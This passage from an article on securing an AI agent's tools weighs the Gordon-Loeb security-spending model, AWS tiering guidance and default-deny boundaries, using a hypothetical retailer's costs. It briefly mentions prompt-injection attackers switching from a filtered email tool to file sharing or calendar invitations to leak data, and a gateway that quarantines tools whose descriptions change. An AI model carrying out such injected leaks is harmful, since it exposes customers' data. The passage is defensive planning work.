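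AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* adds a way for tools to move between bundles. At first, a person makes the final decision on calls that change valuable production data, move money or send sensitive information outside the organisation. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the agent and the person keep agreeing, the organisation can switch to checking calls afterwards, and eventually let the agent carry out that type of operation on its own. AWS recommends keeping some limits permanently, because some consequences are unacceptable however good the agent's record is.

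A good record, like a clean test run, doesn't rule out rare mistakes. After 1,000 refunds with none bad, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 1,090 bad refunds a year at 1,000 a day. The record could justify letting the agent issue small refunds, where a hard limit caps the harm of each mistake, but not large ones.

A tier can also describe an agent instead of a tool. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four scopes:

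1. The agent only reads and recommends.
2. The agent can make changes, but a person approves each one.
3. A person starts the task and the agent completes it within set limits.
4. The agent starts tasks itself and runs with little oversight.

The controls become stricter with each scope. The retailer's support agent picks up tickets without being asked, which would put it in scope 4, although some of its tools can only read public articles. Agent scopes are useful for deciding how closely to monitor each agent, but they don't help much in deciding whether to protect `share_file` or `send_email` first.

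### How much to spend in total

The 40 hours were a given in the example. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, address how large such a budget should be. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. L is the potential loss, already adjusted for the chance that anyone attacks. After the company spends z, the chance of success falls to S(z, v). The net benefit of the spending is

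(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The best amount, z\*, is where the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of the function S, Gordon and Loeb prove that

z\* < vL / e ≈ 0.37 × vL

where vL is the expected loss before any new spending and e is about 2.718. The company should therefore never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, and usually much less.

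A simple member of one of those families shows why. Suppose S = v / (1 + αz), where α measures how effective the spending is. Then

z\* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

The five tools in the example have a combined expected loss of $440,000. If the first $10,000 of spending would halve that loss, the best amount to spend is about $56,000, or 13% of the expected loss, because each dollar beyond that prevents less than a dollar of loss. With this function, the best amount is never more than 25% of the expected loss.

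Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the result to agents. They argue that spending on reviewers, circuit breakers and similar controls is over-insuring if it exceeds a third of the expected harm from the agent's actions.

That conclusion is too firm because the result depends on several assumptions that agent tools often break. The model covers one period and one threat, assumes a risk-neutral company, and excludes catastrophic losses. It also has no fixed costs, so each extra dollar reduces the risk, though by less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that real security spending often comes in discrete amounts and treat the smooth curve as a first approximation.

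Controls on tools reduce risk in large steps rather than gradually. For example, the first three hours of a four-hour credential change remove no risk, and the fourth removes most of it. A control like this is worth building whenever it costs less than the expected loss it removes. Spending $50,000 to remove a $60,000 expected loss is worthwhile, even though the cost is 83% of the loss.

The 37% limit doesn't hold for all smooth curves either. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but make the best amount to spend close to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing one technical condition on smoothness, he got close to 100%. He started from threats that a finite amount of spending can remove entirely, which Gordon and Loeb's conditions exclude. Tool controls can also remove a threat entirely,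 for example by deleting the tool.

Gordon and Loeb's model also assumes that the chance of an attack stays the same whatever the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who learns how strong the defence is and then decides how much effort to put in. With such an attacker, the original model's spending level is too low over a broad range of starting conditions, and a company may reasonably spend up to its full potential loss. Attacks can also come in bursts, which *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adds to the model. A new injection technique could plausibly cause such a burst across all of the retailer's tools at once.

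Even where the limit holds, it doesn't help the retailer choose between tools. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out that the 37% result assumes the company has already found the best set of measures for any given amount of money, which is the problem the retailer still has to solve. The limit is also far above what the retailer would spend in the example. At $66 an hour, the 37 hours of work cost about $2,400, while 37% of $440,000 would pay for more than 2,400 hours. The retailer would run out of engineers' time long before it reached the limit.

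It is more useful for the retailer to compare how much loss the next unit of spending would prevent on each asset. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, does this for an invented manufacturer with 20 groups of data. The company estimates the loss from a breach of each group and the chance that it happens, then adds $1 million at a time wherever the next million prevents more than $1 million of loss. A group worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million, while one worth the same with an 80% chance gets less, because the guide assumes that the first million is especially effective on the most vulnerable data and leaves less loss for later millions to prevent. Similarly, the read-only credential makes further work on `run_sql` a poor use of time, although `run_sql` is still the retailer's most dangerous tool.

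### When the estimates are wrong

The loss figures in the model are guesses, and little data exists to improve them. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action, and incident reports don't provide rates. The retailer can still check whether a wrong guess would change the decision.

Some of these choices hold even if the loss estimates are far off. The read-only credential would stay first on the list unless it removed less than $36,000 of loss, about a quarter of the estimate. Other choices are almost ties. In the 60-hour example, protecting `run_sql` removed $180,000 of loss and protecting the other four tools removed $168,000, so an error of 7% would reverse the order. No one can estimate these losses that accurately, so the retailer should ask which outcome would harm it most. A company that might not survive losing its order history should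 protect `run_sql`, even if that removes slightly less expected loss, because Gordon and Loeb's assumption of indifference to risk doesn't apply to it.

Consequence grades are ordinal, so dividing them by hours to avoid the guesses would make the order of work depend on the numbers chosen for the grades. If R2 counts as 2 and R3 as 3, `run_sql` comes last of the five tools, with 3 / 60 = 0.05. If R2 is 100 and R3 is 1,000, `run_sql` moves up to third. Rough dollar ranges are better because they at least make the disagreement visible. If the retailer has only the grades, it can work down from the highest grade and use hours only to choose between tools with the same grade.

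The model also adds up the harm each control prevents as if the controls worked independently. Suppose the retailer protects `send_email` but not `share_file`, and attackers cause 40% of the prevented harm through `share_file` instead, much as the calendar invitation replaced a filtered email tool in the AgentDojo experiment. The email control would then remove about $32,000 of harm instead of $54,000, and its rate would fall from $4,500 to $2,700 an hour, below every other control on the list. Ranking the two controls as one job makes more sense, since together they remove $84,000 in 17 hours and close both routes out.

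Some controls also depend on others. The $168,000 plan added no control to `run_sql`, so an agent could still change the address on file that the recipient check relies on. The plan therefore overstated the value of that check. This dependence is another reason to begin with the read-only credential, and the figures in the table don't account for it.

Harm from a sequence of calls can't be assigned to any one tool. To leak a customer's address, the retailer's agent has to call both `read_customer_record` and `send_email`. If the retailer counts $20,000 of leaks under both tools, the $168,000 should be $148,000. If it counts them under neither, both tools look safer than they are. Listing harms instead of tools avoids both errors. One row could be "customer data reaches a stranger", with the recipient check, the record filter and the folder limit as possible controls. Another could be "many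 small refunds to one person", with a running total as the control.

Finally, a ranking goes out of date whenever the grades behind it do. AWS warns against keeping the register of approved tools as an unenforced document, because agents will keep finding and calling tools that no one has reviewed. When someone approves a tool, Podala Narasimha's gateway records a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's description and argument types. If the hash changes, the gateway quarantines the tool's server. Like SchemaCaps, this check can't detect a change that affects only the tool's code. The retailer could rank its tools again after any quarantine.

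### A shared default or a ranked list

A shared *default-deny* boundary covers all tools at once and refuses any call that no rule permits. According to Help Net Security, SANS and AWS consider it the most critical pattern for securing agents because it works even when an attacker controls the model.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the boundary takes 200 hours to build, that each tool takes a further 15 minutes to add to the permitted list, and that each tool then causes $2,000 less expected loss a year. For n tools, the loss removed per hour is

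2,000n / (200 + n/4)

With the retailer's eight tools, this is about $79 an hour, far below any control in the table. With 480 tools it is $3,000 an hour, the same as the full boundary on `run_sql`, and it keeps rising towards $8,000 as the number of tools grows. The break-even point depends heavily on the guesses, but a large platform is much more likely than a small one to benefit from the default.

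The number of decisions also grows with the number of agents. With 50 agents and 300 tools, engineers who set access for each pair separately face 15,000 decisions, which AWS calls an "unmanageable combinatorial explosion". If they sort the tools into tiers and assign each agent a set of tiers, they make about 350 decisions instead. AWS also warns that very detailed access rules lead to misunderstandings and workarounds that weaken security. A few rules that people understand may therefore protect tools better than hundreds of precise ones.

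A fail-safe default is also the better choice when the ranking is likely to be wrong or incomplete, because it refuses tools that nobody has ranked yet and missing permissions soon come to light. For example, Podala Narasimha's table of tiers says that restarting a service in a development environment should run automatically, but his sample policy has no rule that allows it. Users would notice the mistake the first time a restart was refused.

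But a default based only on tool names leaves in place the expected losses from `issue_refund`, `send_email` and `read_customer_record`, which the retailer's agents need every day. Removing those losses requires argument rules, which somebody has to write one tool at a time, in the order of the ranking.

Ranking also determines what to do while the boundary is being built. The 200 hours of work might be spread over several months, and the platform is exposed throughout. Changing a credential or putting a limit inside a tool takes a few hours and doesn't depend on the boundary. These changes also make the boundary easier to build. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that runtime rules work best when the agent has only a narrow set of tools and credentials. In Koch's example, a purchasing agent should order only from approved suppliers, which is much easier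 to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools. Koch also suggests using human review or a later audit, instead of the boundary, for rules that take human judgement to apply, such as whether a supplier ranking is fair.

The same order can apply to monitoring. SANS and AWS recommend recording the activity of the highest-risk agents first, for at least 30 days, before tuning any alarms. Help Net Security notes that these agents keep running while the data accumulates. On the retailer's platform, an agent with an unrestricted `run_sql` should therefore get the read-only credential before monitoring starts.

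A platform that already has many agents can begin by logging the calls that the boundary would refuse, because refusing everything by default would at once break calls that nobody remembered to permit. Engineers then write permits for the legitimate calls, starting with the tools that agents use most, and argument rules for the dangerous tools, starting at the top of the ranking. They can immediately refuse tools that no agent has called for a month, since few people will notice.

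The 37 hours of work in the example leave the retailer three of its 40 hours. With only eight tools and one host, that should be enough time to build a simple version of the default, in which the host rejects any tool whose name isn't on a list of eight. The retailer can put off the general boundary until it has many more tools, or more agents than one team can keep track of.
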